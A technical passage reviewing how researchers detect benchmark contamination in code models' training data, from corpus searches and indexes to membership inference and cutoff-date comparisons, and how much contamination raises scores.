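The file-length effect probably helps explain which benchmarks had high leakage ratios in the whole-file search. QuixBugs, which had a leakage ratio of 100%, keeps each program in its own file, and people who post LeetCode solutions often do the same. HumanEval and MBPP consist of single functions, which programmers usually keep in a file with other code. Zhou and colleagues found no leaked items in 26 of 33 code generation benchmarks, and describe benchmarks with such low ratios as suitable for reliable evaluation. That conclusion is too reassuring for benchmarks made of short functions, because the whole-file search would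 have missed most copies.

It also misses copied methods, which may be the most common kind of copying. Hernández López and colleagues cite a study of 23,000 open-source Java projects in which duplicated methods were more common than duplicated files.

SWE-bench Verified may be affected too. Zhou and colleagues found 53 of its 500 items (10.6%) in StarCoder's data, while Wu and colleagues found the fixes for 78.9% in The Stack v2. The Stack v2 is newer and much larger, which explains some of the difference. The searches also differed, because Wu and colleagues looked for the fix itself, which a file can contain without closely resembling the whole benchmark item.

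### How comparing structure produces false matches

Riddell and colleagues' method can match programs that do different things. One MBPP problem is to count the positive numbers in a list, and the reference solution counts every number that is `>= 0`. A function in The Stack that counts the numbers `<= 0` received a similarity score of 100, because the structural comparison ignored the direction of the inequality. In another case, the method matched a reference solution that returns the last digit of a number with `n % 10` to a function that doubles a number with `b << 1`.

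Riddell and colleagues acknowledge that their results include false positives, and the matches they list give a rough idea of how common false positives are. They found at least ten perfect matches in The Stack for 17 MBPP problems, and they print one example for each problem. In 14 of the 17 examples, the matching code does the same thing as the reference solution, so outright errors are a minority.

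Most of the correct matches are too generic to suggest copying. Seven of the 17 reference solutions have a one-line function body, such as `return min(xs)` or `return n*(n + 1)`. One of the longer solutions does look copied, or taken from a shared source. It recursively sums n, n − 2, n − 4 and so on, and the match in The Stack has the same code and the same name, `sum_series`.

HumanEval's reference solutions are even shorter because the function's opening line is part of the problem statement. One problem is to count the collisions between n cars driving from left to right and n cars driving the other way. The reference solution is `return n**2`. The hard part is realising that every car meets all n cars coming the other way, and a model can't learn that from an unrelated file that squares a number.

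The Pile includes code from GitHub and dates from 2020, the year before OpenAI published HumanEval, so it can't contain copies of the benchmark. Riddell and colleagues still found perfect matches in it for 20 of the 164 HumanEval solutions, or 12.2%. They also found perfect matches in The Stack for 16 of these, so about half of the 31 HumanEval solutions they found there were code that people had written before the benchmark existed.

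The equivalent overlap reported for MBPP must be wrong. Riddell and colleagues report only two problems with perfect matches in both corpora, but three problems appear in both of their lists of frequent matches: finding the next smaller number, finding the smallest number in a list and counting the true values in a list.

Their results also suggest that StarCoder's filter treated very short solutions differently. Li and colleagues say they removed files containing HumanEval solutions, yet `return n**2` was still in the data. Deleting every file with that line would surely have removed more than the 558 Python files they report removing. The filter may have skipped short solutions or searched for them together with other text.

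The share of matches also depends heavily on the cutoff. Counting any score above 80 as a match raises the share of HumanEval solutions with a match in The Stack from 18.9% to 63.4%. Riddell and colleagues say that two programs are typically no longer similar once the score falls to 70.

Besides returning false matches, the search could miss real exposure. Riddell and colleagues looked only for the reference solution and only in Python files. A model could have learned from a different correct solution, or from a Java version of the same one. The 18.9% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of problems the training data could have helped with. The three matches that Zhou and colleagues confirmed by hand are a more reliable minimum, but the true number is probably much higher.

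### Errors and averages in the published figures

Zhou and colleagues list 108 leaked APPS problems out of 10,000 but give the leakage ratio as 10.8%, a figure they repeat in their main findings. The correct ratio is 1.08%, unless they searched for only 1,000 of the problems, which they don't mention doing. At 1.08%, APPS drops out of the ten benchmarks with the highest ratios, and the average for code generation falls from 0.62% to 0.32%.

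The averages are also easy to misread because every benchmark counts equally, regardless of size. Zhou and colleagues give an average of 4.8% for the 36 Python benchmarks. QuixBugs has only 40 of the about 46,000 Python items, but removing it lowers the average to 2.0%. BigCloneBench is a similar outlier in Java.

| | Average as published | Average without the outlier | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
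| Python benchmarks | 4.8% | 2.0% | QuixBugs (100%) |
| Java benchmarks | 2.8% | 0.7% | BigCloneBench (55.7%) |
| Program repair benchmarks | 12.5% | 1.5% | QuixBugs (100%) |

Of all the Python items pooled together, 606 (1.3%) leaked. This figure still counts some items twice, because Zhou and colleagues list both SWE-bench and its subset SWE-bench Verified.

The program repair average matters most because Zhou and colleagues use it to argue that researchers should be especially careful when testing models on this task. Seven of the nine program repair benchmarks had ratios below 0.5%, and the average is high because of QuixBugs and, to a lesser extent, BugsInPy at 11.0%. Caution may still be justified, but these averages are weak evidence for it.

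### What a thorough search costs

Riddell and colleagues estimated that searching The Stack's Python files for MBPP alone would take 520,000 CPU hours, or about 169 days on a machine with 128 processor cores. To save time, they used Dolos to compare the structure of only the 500 stretches of text most textually similar to each reference solution. They could therefore miss a heavily renamed copy if 500 other stretches were more similar as text.

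MinHash takes much less computation, but the whole-file search needed people to check its results. Two annotators checked each of the 6,700 flagged pairs, which required more than 13,000 labels. Much of this effort went to false alarms. For one Java code-review benchmark, the annotators rejected all 1,330 pairs that MinHash flagged.

A third approach is searching by meaning, which can find reworded problems as well as copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes a search of 260 GB of training data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers used a model to convert each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. This took about two days on eight H100 GPUs. At the same rate, the 15.9 TB of code in version 3's training set would take about four months.

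For each benchmark problem, the researchers took the 100 closest matches from each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether each match was equivalent to the problem. Every MBPP problem had at least one equivalent, as did 76% of a set of problems from the contest website Codeforces. They defined equivalence broadly, counting training examples that posed a more general problem or supplied the key idea.

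The 100% figure for MBPP is less impressive than it sounds. When the researchers checked the judge against pairs they had labelled by hand, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't equivalent. Suppose a problem has no real equivalent among 100 candidates, and the judge makes this mistake 5.5% of the time. The probability that it accepts at least one candidate is:

$$1 - 0.945^{100} \approx 0.997$$

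By this measure, nearly every problem would appear contaminated even if none were. The researchers had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which should have removed many errors. But even if only 1% of wrong pairs passed both checks, 63% of problems would have a false match. The result is still plausible for MBPP because its problems are basic exercises. One of the confirmed matches is a function for flattening a nested list, which many programmers have written.

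### Data Portraits and the case of Defects4J

Researchers can build an index of the corpus so that they don't have to read all of it for every search. The smallest kind of index records only whether a piece of text is present. Marone and Van Durme proposed this kind in *Data Portraits* (2023) and recommended that developers publish one with every dataset and model.

A Data Portrait uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a piece of text, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a text, the program runs it through the same hash functions and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any bit is 0, the text was never added. If all are 1, it was probably added, though other texts may have set the same bits.

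According to Li and colleagues, the portrait of StarCoder's training data records strings of 50 characters and takes up 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the data. That is roughly 12 bits per string if the strings don't overlap. A well-tuned Bloom filter with that many bits per string wrongly reports about 0.3% of absent strings as present. A method of 500 characters contains 451 overlapping strings of 50 characters, so one or two would match by chance. An isolated match is therefore weak evidence that the text is in the corpus, but a series of matches exactly 50 characters apart is strong evidence.

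Storing only every fiftieth string keeps the portrait small but makes it less sensitive. A copied passage is certain to contain a complete stored string only if it is at least 99 characters long. The solution to HumanEval's `incr_list` problem has 25 characters, so on its own it is too short for the portrait to detect. The portrait also can't show which file a match came from.

Lee and colleagues used this portrait to look for Defects4J, the collection of Java faults. They checked 345 bugs and treated a bug as compromised if the portrait matched at least 90% of either the faulty method or the test that reveals the bug. By this standard, 39% of the methods and 35% of the tests were in StarCoder's data, and 59% of the bugs were compromised. Across projects, the share of compromised bugs ranged from 35% for Closure to 92% for Time.

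Zhou and colleagues also searched StarCoder's data for Defects4J and found only 2 of 483 items, or 0.41%. The two teams used different versions of the benchmark, but that can't plausibly explain such a large difference. The portrait can match a method anywhere in the corpus, while the whole-file search finds a benchmark item only if it is similar to a file overall. So Lee and colleagues' figure is much better evidence of whether the projects' code was in the training data.

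The 59% figure is weaker evidence that the corpus contained the fixes, because either the faulty or the corrected version of a method could produce a 90% match. Only matches that broke off at the bug suggest that the corrected version was present, and the figure counts these together with the other matches.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* describes a newer portrait for StarCoder2's training data, which also includes non-code sources such as textbooks and papers. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) used this portrait to check whether pairs of small bugs and their fixes were in The Stack v2. According to the paper, the stored strings are 50 tokens long. Many one-line fixes are shorter than that, so researchers have to include some of the surrounding code in the search. If they include only the code before the fix, a match may cover that code and none of the fix.

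### Indexes that return the matching text

StarCoder's developers also built a full search index with Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. The index ignores capitalization and ranks files by how many short sequences they share with the query, giving more weight to rare sequences. Unlike the portrait, it can return the matching files and find copies with small changes. But its ranked list doesn't show how many exact matches there are, and *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of index takes up about twice as much space as the text.

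*Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search tool that finds and counts exact matches with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the section it searches. This takes about 40 steps in a corpus of a trillion tokens. However, the index takes up about six times as much space as the text.

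Xu and colleagues reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text by using an FM-index, a method often used to search DNA sequences. The FM-index stores a rearranged, compressed copy of the text and one in every 32 entries of the suffix array, and the other entries are recalculated when needed. They indexed 46 TB of text in 50 days on a single machine. Searches are slower with this method, taking seconds instead of a fraction of a second.

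They then used the index to search for questions from 24 benchmarks, counting a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its 50-character strings appeared in a corpus. The coding benchmarks had almost no contamination. HumanEval had no contaminated questions in the Pile and one in a web crawl from February 2025, and at most 1.4% of MBPP questions were contaminated in any corpus. Riddell and colleagues had found solutions to 12.2% of HumanEval in the Pile. Both results can be right, because Riddell and colleagues searched for solutions, which many people write independently, rather than for the questions themselves.

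Exact search can miss code whose formatting has changed. For example, moving a Python function into a class adds spaces to the start of every line, so a search for the whole function finds nothing. Searching for one distinctive line avoids this. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, users can also search for several phrases that occur close together, within 100 tokens by default. A search for two distinctive lines from `reverse` would still find the function after someone indented it. The smaller FM-index can't search for nearby phrases efficiently.

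*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that also finds phrases with similar, added or missing words. For the query "olympics gold medal", the program starts with words similar to "olympics", adds words similar to "gold", and drops any combination that doesn't occur in the corpus. It then does the same for "medal". Dropping combinations early keeps the search fast. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.3 seconds. The index takes up 21.6 TB.

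Yoneda and colleagues tested it on web text, and it may work less well on code. The similarity score depends mostly on the worst-matching word, so replacing one word with an unrelated one could be enough to hide a copy. People rewording prose usually choose related words, but a programmer can rename `num` to `x` or `apples` without changing what the program does.

| Index | Size compared with the text | What it finds | Code it covers |
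|---|---|---|---|
| Data Portraits | About 3% | Whether exact text is present | Training data of StarCoder and StarCoder2 |
| Elasticsearch | About 200% | Similar files, in ranked order | StarCoder's training data |
| infini-gram | About 600% | Exact matches | Code in mixed collections such as the Pile |
| infini-gram mini | 44% | Exact matches | Code in the Pile and in web crawls |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 21.6 TB for 1.4 trillion tokens | Matches with similar words | No dedicated code corpus |

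The public indexes don't cover the main code corpora well. The infini-gram service indexes the Pile, RedPajama and the training data for several OLMo models, among other corpora. The *API Endpoint* page for infini-gram mini lists about 83 TB of text, nearly all from web crawls, the latest from July 2025. Neither service lists any version of The Stack.

Many research groups could build an index of version 3. If code compresses as well as web text, an FM-index of the 15.9 TB training set would be about 7 TB, and one machine like the one Xu and colleagues used could build it in about 17 days. Researchers could then search for distinctive lines from each benchmark solution and compare the solution's structure with only the files that matched. This would miss copies in which someone had changed every distinctive line, but it would take far less computing time than checking every file.

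## Testing for contamination when the training data is closed

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for benchmark items and can only test the model itself. They can measure how confidently it predicts a benchmark's text, ask it to recite an item, or check whether it does worse on problems written after its training. These tests assume that a model behaves differently on text it has seen. The results are harder to interpret for code, because a good model can predict much of a program it has never seen.

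### Perplexity and Min-K%

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Anyone who can read these probabilities, which is always possible with open weights, can measure how well the model predicts a text. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

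Perplexity is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty, and it rises as the predictions get worse. A low value suggests that the model may have seen the text.

Min-K% uses only the k% of tokens that the model found least likely. If E is the number of these tokens, the score is their average log probability:

$$\text{Min-K\%} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in \text{lowest } k\%} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

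The method assumes that unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives low probability, while memorised text doesn't. Suppose a line of code has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.9 but an unusual variable name only 0.01. The line's perplexity is 1.74. If the model had memorised the line and gave the name 0.9 as well, the perplexity would be 1.11. Min-20% averages the log-probabilities of only the two least likely tokens, so its score would change much more, from −2.36 to −0.11.

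Zhou and colleagues tested whether low perplexity identifies leaked benchmark items, using 1,300 items that their annotators had labelled, half of them leaked and half not. For three StarCoder models, they measured what share of the items with the lowest perplexity had leaked. It was mostly between 40% and 50%, while picking items at random would have given 50%. Among items with a perplexity above 10, leaked ones were much more common than non-leaked ones, the opposite of what the method assumes.

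This trial was unusually hard because the non-leaked items came from pairs that MinHash had flagged and the annotators had rejected, so each one resembled something in the training data. The set also mixed several programming languages and tasks, which can differ in perplexity for reasons unrelated to leakage. The trial didn't include Min-K%.

### Membership inference on code

Perplexity and Min-K% are membership inference methods, used for guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, compared nine such methods on eight code models. They collected 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half came from The Stack and the training data for DeepSeek-Coder. The other half came from popular repositories created after January 2024, when all eight models were already out, or from other commits made after that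 date.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen seen function above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The table shows the Python results for six of the methods. The last column gives the share of seen functions that each method finds when it wrongly flags 5% of the unseen ones.

| Method | What it uses | Average AUC | Seen functions found |
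|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probability of all tokens | 0.612 | 10.6% |
| Min-K% (lowest 30%) | Probability of the least likely tokens | 0.608 | 10.3% |
| zlib | Perplexity, adjusted for how well the text compresses | 0.589 | 9.5% |
| AdvPrompt-MIA | Reaction to small changes in the code | 0.565 | 9.0% |
| CodeMI | Patterns learned from substitute models with known training data | 0.511 | 0.0% |
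| ReCaLL | Effect of putting unseen code before the function | 0.796 | 28.1% |

These error rates make the results for individual items close to useless. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have leaked. At the threshold in the table, perplexity would flag about 11 leaked items and 45 that hadn't leaked. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) proposes using membership inference on students' assignments and treats a positive result as a sign that the model has seen or memorised the code. That conclusion is too strong if the detector is no better than these.

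The two methods designed for code, CodeMI and AdvPrompt-MIA, did worse than plain perplexity. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025), which introduced AdvPrompt-MIA, had reported that changing the prompts made it easier to detect code the model had seen in training. It also warned that small substitute models often behave differently from large ones, which may explain CodeMI's poor result.

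Contamination is hard to detect in code partly because grammar determines many of the tokens in a program. After `for i`, a Python model will predict `in` whether or not it has seen the line before. Names are less predictable, but a variable's first appearance is hard to predict even in code the model was trained on. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* suggests this is why Min-K%, which concentrates on the least likely tokens, doesn't beat perplexity.

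Short functions are even harder to detect. With StarCoder2's 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC for perplexity was 0.615 for functions of 200 to 300 tokens but only 0.536 for those of 100 to 200, and many solutions in HumanEval and MBPP are even shorter. Editing functions the model had seen also made them harder to detect. Renaming their variables lowered the same model's AUC from 0.608 to 0.548, and rewriting some statements as well lowered it to 0.466, so the edited copies looked slightly less familiar than code the model had never seen. Using another model to rewrite all the code in a conventional style before testing recovered some of the loss.

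ReCaLL did best, but it may partly be detecting the age of the code. It puts unseen functions in front of the function under test and measures how much the model's probabilities for that function change. The added functions came from the same recent period as the unseen half of the dataset. They shared some runs of four or more tokens with that half and none with the seen half, so they could have helped the model predict the unseen code for reasons unrelated to memory.

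Perplexity is also sensitive to the age of the code. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the unseen functions with newer ones and kept the models and the seen functions the same. The AUC for perplexity rose from 0.578 with the original functions to 0.629 with functions from late 2025 and 0.738 with functions from 2026. The models' memory of the seen functions can't have changed, so the increase came from the newer code being less familiar to them.

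### Judging a whole benchmark

Weak evidence about single items can add up over a whole benchmark. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods that combine evidence in this way.

LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect texts with a reference set that was certainly not in the model's training data. It computes several membership scores for each text, such as perplexity and Min-K%, and trains a simple classifier on some of the texts to combine these scores. A statistical test on the remaining texts then checks whether the combined scores indicate membership more strongly for the suspect set than for the reference set. This works only if the two sets are otherwise alike. If the suspect problems are easier, they will be more predictable to the model even if it was trained on neither set.

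Post-Hoc Dataset Inference creates a reference set when no suitable one exists. It cuts the suspect texts into snippets, trains a small model on half of them, and uses that model to write artificial endings for the other half. One classifier then tries to tell the real endings from the artificial ones by their text alone, while a second can also use the tested model's membership scores. If the second classifier does better, the tested model was probably trained on the real endings. The method depends on the artificial endings being convincing.

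The third method, CoDeC, needs no reference set. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, noticed that showing a model an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps it predict the next item, because the example reveals the format and style. If the model already knows the dataset, the example adds little and can interfere with what it has memorised. For each item x, CoDeC computes the change in average log probability when another item from the same dataset comes first:

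$$\Delta(x) = \log p_{\text{with example}}(x) - \log p_{\text{alone}}(x)$$

The contamination score is the share of items on which an example lowers the model's confidence. If this happens on 131 of HumanEval's 164 problems, the score is 80%, with a standard error of about three percentage points.

Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, for instance because their items have so little in common that an example acts as noise, so they recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. On models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%.

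A high score still doesn't show that the test questions were in the training data. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it also got a high score on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. Training on a benchmark's official training set could have the same effect.

### Why the methods fail on real benchmarks

Zarzecki and colleagues ran the three methods on 25 models whose training data was at least partly known. Of the 335 results, 201 (60%) were correct. The totals for each method are below, with uncertain results counted as wrong.

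| Models tested | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, on parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, on question benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models | 18 of 28 | Not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish-language models | 47 of 66 | Not tested | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 (73%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 71 of 144 (49%) |

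The Pythia tests were the most controlled, because the models had trained on the Pile but not on its held-out test portion, and the two portions are very similar. The researchers used only 2,000 documents from each source to imitate the size of a benchmark. LLM Dataset Inference gave no false alarms, but it missed the training portion of the Pile's web pages for all four models. CoDeC flagged both portions of every source as training data, so it was right half the time.

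The assumption of similar sets failed in a more realistic case, OLMo 2. Its developers had trained it on the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but not on those from MMLU or DROP, a reading test. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training questions of all three. A likely explanation is that a benchmark's training and test questions differ in difficulty or style, and the method treats that difference as a sign of memorisation. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference gave 13 correct results, only one more than a method that never flagged anything would have given.

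Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed on Pythia mainly because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator. The text-only classifier could already tell real endings from generated ones with an AUC of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, so membership scores could improve little on it. With a generator trained on nearly the full data, that AUC fell to about 0.5 to 0.57, and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 of 32.

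The study included no code generation benchmarks, where both problems would probably be worse. Its version of LLM Dataset Inference used 250 texts from each set to train the classifier and at least 1,000 for the final test, while HumanEval has only 164 problems. HumanEval also has no separate training set to compare with, so a tester would have to write new problems in the same style.

Zarzecki and colleagues then applied LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC to three families of models with undisclosed training data: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The tests flagged most of the models on at least some benchmarks. Gemma 3 had consistently lower CoDeC scores and was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference didn't flag for GSM8K's training questions. They infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on those questions, but present the results as a comparison between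 families because nobody outside the companies can check the training data. Their caution is justified, because LLM Dataset Inference missed the training questions of one medical benchmark for every model they tested.

### Tests that need only the model's output

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so testers can only use the text a model produces. The simplest approach is to give the model the start of a benchmark item and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Yang and colleagues mention two alternatives. TS-Guessing hides one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in, which is hard to do from knowledge of the subject alone. CDD examines the distribution of the model's outputs, on the theory that they vary less when the model is reproducing a memorised answer.

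Coding problems rarely have wrong answers to hide, and in the other two tests, skill can look like memory. Given the first three lines of the `reverse` function, many programmers would write the rest exactly as it appears in the reference solution. A model may also answer `return n**2` every time because that is the obvious solution. A model gives stronger evidence of contamination when it recalls something it couldn't have worked out, such as the wording of an error message in a SWE-bench gold patch. OpenAI looked for this kind of recall when it probed three models on SWE-bench Verified.

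A model that doesn't reproduce a benchmark item may still have been trained on it. Fine-tuning can make models less likely to reproduce their training data, and a model can learn from a text without memorising every word.

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea behind CoDeC to models that return only text. They give the model part of a document and ask for the next token, once with similar documents in front and once without. Most predictions stay the same. The score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In one patent that a small Pythia model had seen, the extra context made 11 correct predictions wrong and corrected two, for a score of 0.85. In an unseen patent, it made one correct prediction wrong and corrected ten, for a score of 0.09.

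Only about 10% of positions change, so checking every token would waste most of the queries. The method checks 16 tokens per document, chosen from words that also appear in the same order in the added context. For 100 documents, this takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models, the method separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.952. A word-for-word completion test averaged 0.732, and CoDeC, which needs token probabilities, averaged 0.961.

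The method also distinguished GitHub files in the Pile from HumanEval problems, which were released after the Pile, with an AUC of 0.896. But GitHub files and HumanEval problems differ in many ways besides whether the model has seen them, so this result doesn't show that the method would detect HumanEval if it leaked into the training data. The researchers say the method is unsuited to comparing seen and unseen parts of the same dataset.

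The method worked poorly on the five commercial models that Lau and colleagues tried. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, datasets that the models had very likely seen scored about the same as material from 2026. The researchers think strong models already predict most tokens correctly, leaving few predictions for the context to change. If so, the test gets weaker as models improve. It also requires a service that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn that option for newer models.

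### Comparing problems from before and after the cutoff

Another kind of test compares a model's scores on problems published before and after its developer stopped collecting training data, if that date is known. The model can't have trained on the later problems, so a sharp drop in its score on them suggests that it trained on some of the earlier ones.

A model may do worse on later problems simply because they are harder. To address this, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub. If GPT-4 had learned solutions from GitHub, it should do better on frequently mentioned problems, but only those from before its September 2021 cutoff. They tested this on 8,116 problems from the contest website Codeforces and included each problem's official difficulty rating in the analysis.

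Before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a problem's GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 4.5%. After the cutoff, there was no effect. The later problems had less time to collect mentions, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because the estimate for them was precise enough to rule out a 4.5% effect. Even before the cutoff, the effect was small. If GPT-4 would otherwise pass 30% of a problem's tests, a one-unit increase would raise that to about 31%.

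The other results are weaker. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the increase in odds was 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after it, and the margins of error overlap. On Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, neither model solved any of the later problems. The drop is striking, but with no correct answers, nobody can check whether the link with GitHub disappeared.

Difficulty ratings may not capture every change in the problems. On Codeforces, the median input in the publicly shown tests grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. Roberts and colleagues also say that they can't rule out some other factor that affected both exposure and performance. In tests based on real software, newer code may also use libraries the model has never encountered, so a lower score could mean that the model's general knowledge is out of date, not that it had memorised the earlier answers.

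Researchers still use dates in this way. Lau and colleagues compared each commercial model's contamination scores with its scores on recent material, including questions from a 2026 maths competition. But the developers of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro haven't stated when they stopped collecting data, so the training data for those models may include some of the recent material. Even a published cutoff can be unreliable, since OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of later data. Continuously refreshed benchmarks also rely on dates, adding new problems as models come out.

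### The dispute over proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that membership inference can't provide convincing evidence that a developer trained on a particular text. Such evidence requires a known false-positive rate, which is the probability that the test would flag the text even if the model had been trained without it. To measure that rate, a tester would have to train the model many times without the text. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data, and for a large model it would also be too expensive.

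To estimate how often a contamination test raises false alarms, testers usually run it on other texts that the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues object that this doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly flag the text in question. Suppose that half of all models trained without that text would still predict it well by chance, while every model would predict the other unseen texts poorly. The tester would see no false alarms, although the real rate for that text is 50%. This can happen with code, because a short standard function is easy to predict even if most unseen functions aren't.

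Choosing comparison texts from just before and just after the cutoff makes the two groups more alike, but the test then can't be used on older texts. It couldn't show, for example, whether a recent model had trained on HumanEval, which dates from 2021. Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts can falsely suggest that a model trained on the text. A model trained on web pages about Harry Potter, but not on the books, would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version in which the hero had a different name. Likewise, a model could learn a benchmark problem from a blog post about it.

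Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. An author can insert a random string, called a canary, before publishing a text. If the author picked it from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of equally likely strings, and the model ranks it among the k most probable, the false-positive rate is at most:

$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

If a benchmark's creator inserts a string chosen at random from 1,000 possibilities, a test that flags a model when the real string ranks in its top ten has a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The creator can also watermark the text by subtly favouring certain words. If a benchmark is already public without such a marker, a tester can instead try to get the model to reproduce a long passage. With $|\mathcal{P}|$ prompts and $|\mathcal{U}|$ roughly equally plausible continuations, the false-positive rate is about $|\mathcal{P}|/|\mathcal{U}|$. For a one-line function with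 perhaps ten sensible versions, even a single successful prompt proves very little. A 30-line patch has far more possible versions, so reproducing it exactly is much stronger evidence.

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reply. Its method can be added to existing tests and is meant to guarantee a limit on the expected share of false alarms among the texts they flag. That would help estimate how much of a benchmark leaked. But the limit applies on average over many texts, while Zhang and colleagues are asking about the error rate for one particular text.

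Someone judging a benchmark score doesn't usually need to prove that a particular file was in the training data. Zawalski and colleagues concede that a high CoDeC score isn't proof, but argue that it can still show that a model depends on patterns specific to the benchmark, whether it learned them from the original or from closely related data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag unseen texts that resemble seen ones. That could lead to a false accusation in a copyright case, but it is less serious for benchmarks because a close copy of a problem can raise a score just as the original can.

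This reply works best for distinctive items such as long patches. For basic exercises, a model may assign the solution a high probability simply because it has learned to program.

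## How much contamination raises scores

Finding benchmark solutions in a training corpus doesn't show how much they raised a model's score. The model might have solved the same problems anyway, or failed them despite the exposure. To estimate the effect, some researchers compare a model's scores on problems it has and hasn't seen. Others deliberately train models on benchmark items and measure how much their scores change.

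### Scores on seen and unseen problems

Let λ be the share of a benchmark's items that a model has seen. Its overall score S is then a weighted average of its scores on the seen and unseen items:

$$S = \lambda\, s_{seen} + (1-\lambda)\, s_{unseen}$$

Subtracting the unseen score from both sides gives:

$$S - s_{unseen} = \lambda\,(s_{seen} - s_{unseen})$$

Subtracting the score on unseen items from the headline score shows how much the seen items raise it. If the two groups are equally hard and exposure explains the whole gap between their scores, this difference is the inflation from contamination. If the seen items are easier, the inflation is smaller than this difference.

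This formula can be applied to the results Riddell and colleagues published for StarCoderBase-15.5B, the version of StarCoder before its extra training on Python. A problem counts as seen if its reference solution has a perfect match in The Stack.

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Problems seen | 31 of 164 | 104 of 500 |
| Score on seen problems | 64.5% | 71.2% |
| Score on unseen problems | 22.6% | 33.8% |
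| Overall score | 30.5% | 41.6% |
| λ times the gap | 7.9 points | 7.8 points |

On HumanEval, λ is 0.189 and the gap is 41.9 points, so their product is 7.9 points. Exposure could therefore account for up to about a quarter of the model's HumanEval score and a fifth of its MBPP score, provided the seen problems are no harder than the rest.

### Are the seen problems easier?

Some of the seen HumanEval problems are trivial. One asks for the length of a string, and the solution is `return len(string)`. A code model should get this right whether or not it has seen it before, so at least part of the HumanEval gap probably arises because the seen problems are easier.

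A finer breakdown supports the same conclusion. Riddell and colleagues rescored the model after removing problems whose best match scored 100, then those above 90, then those above 80. The differences between successive results give the number of problems the model solved in each band of match scores.

| Best match in The Stack | HumanEval problems | Solved by StarCoderBase-15.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 20 (65%) |
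| Above 90 but below 100 | 34 | 15 (44%) |
| Above 80, up to 90 | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| 80 or lower | 60 | 12 (20%) |

The model did worse on problems with a fairly close match in the training code than on those without one (the bottom row). If similar training code were the main reason for success, the bottom row should have the lowest score. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance, but other differences between the problems may well matter more than similarity.

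A better way to separate exposure from difficulty is to test a model that hasn't seen the solutions. If c is the score StarCoderBase would have got on the seen problems without exposure, the inflation is:

$$\lambda\,(s_{seen} - c)$$

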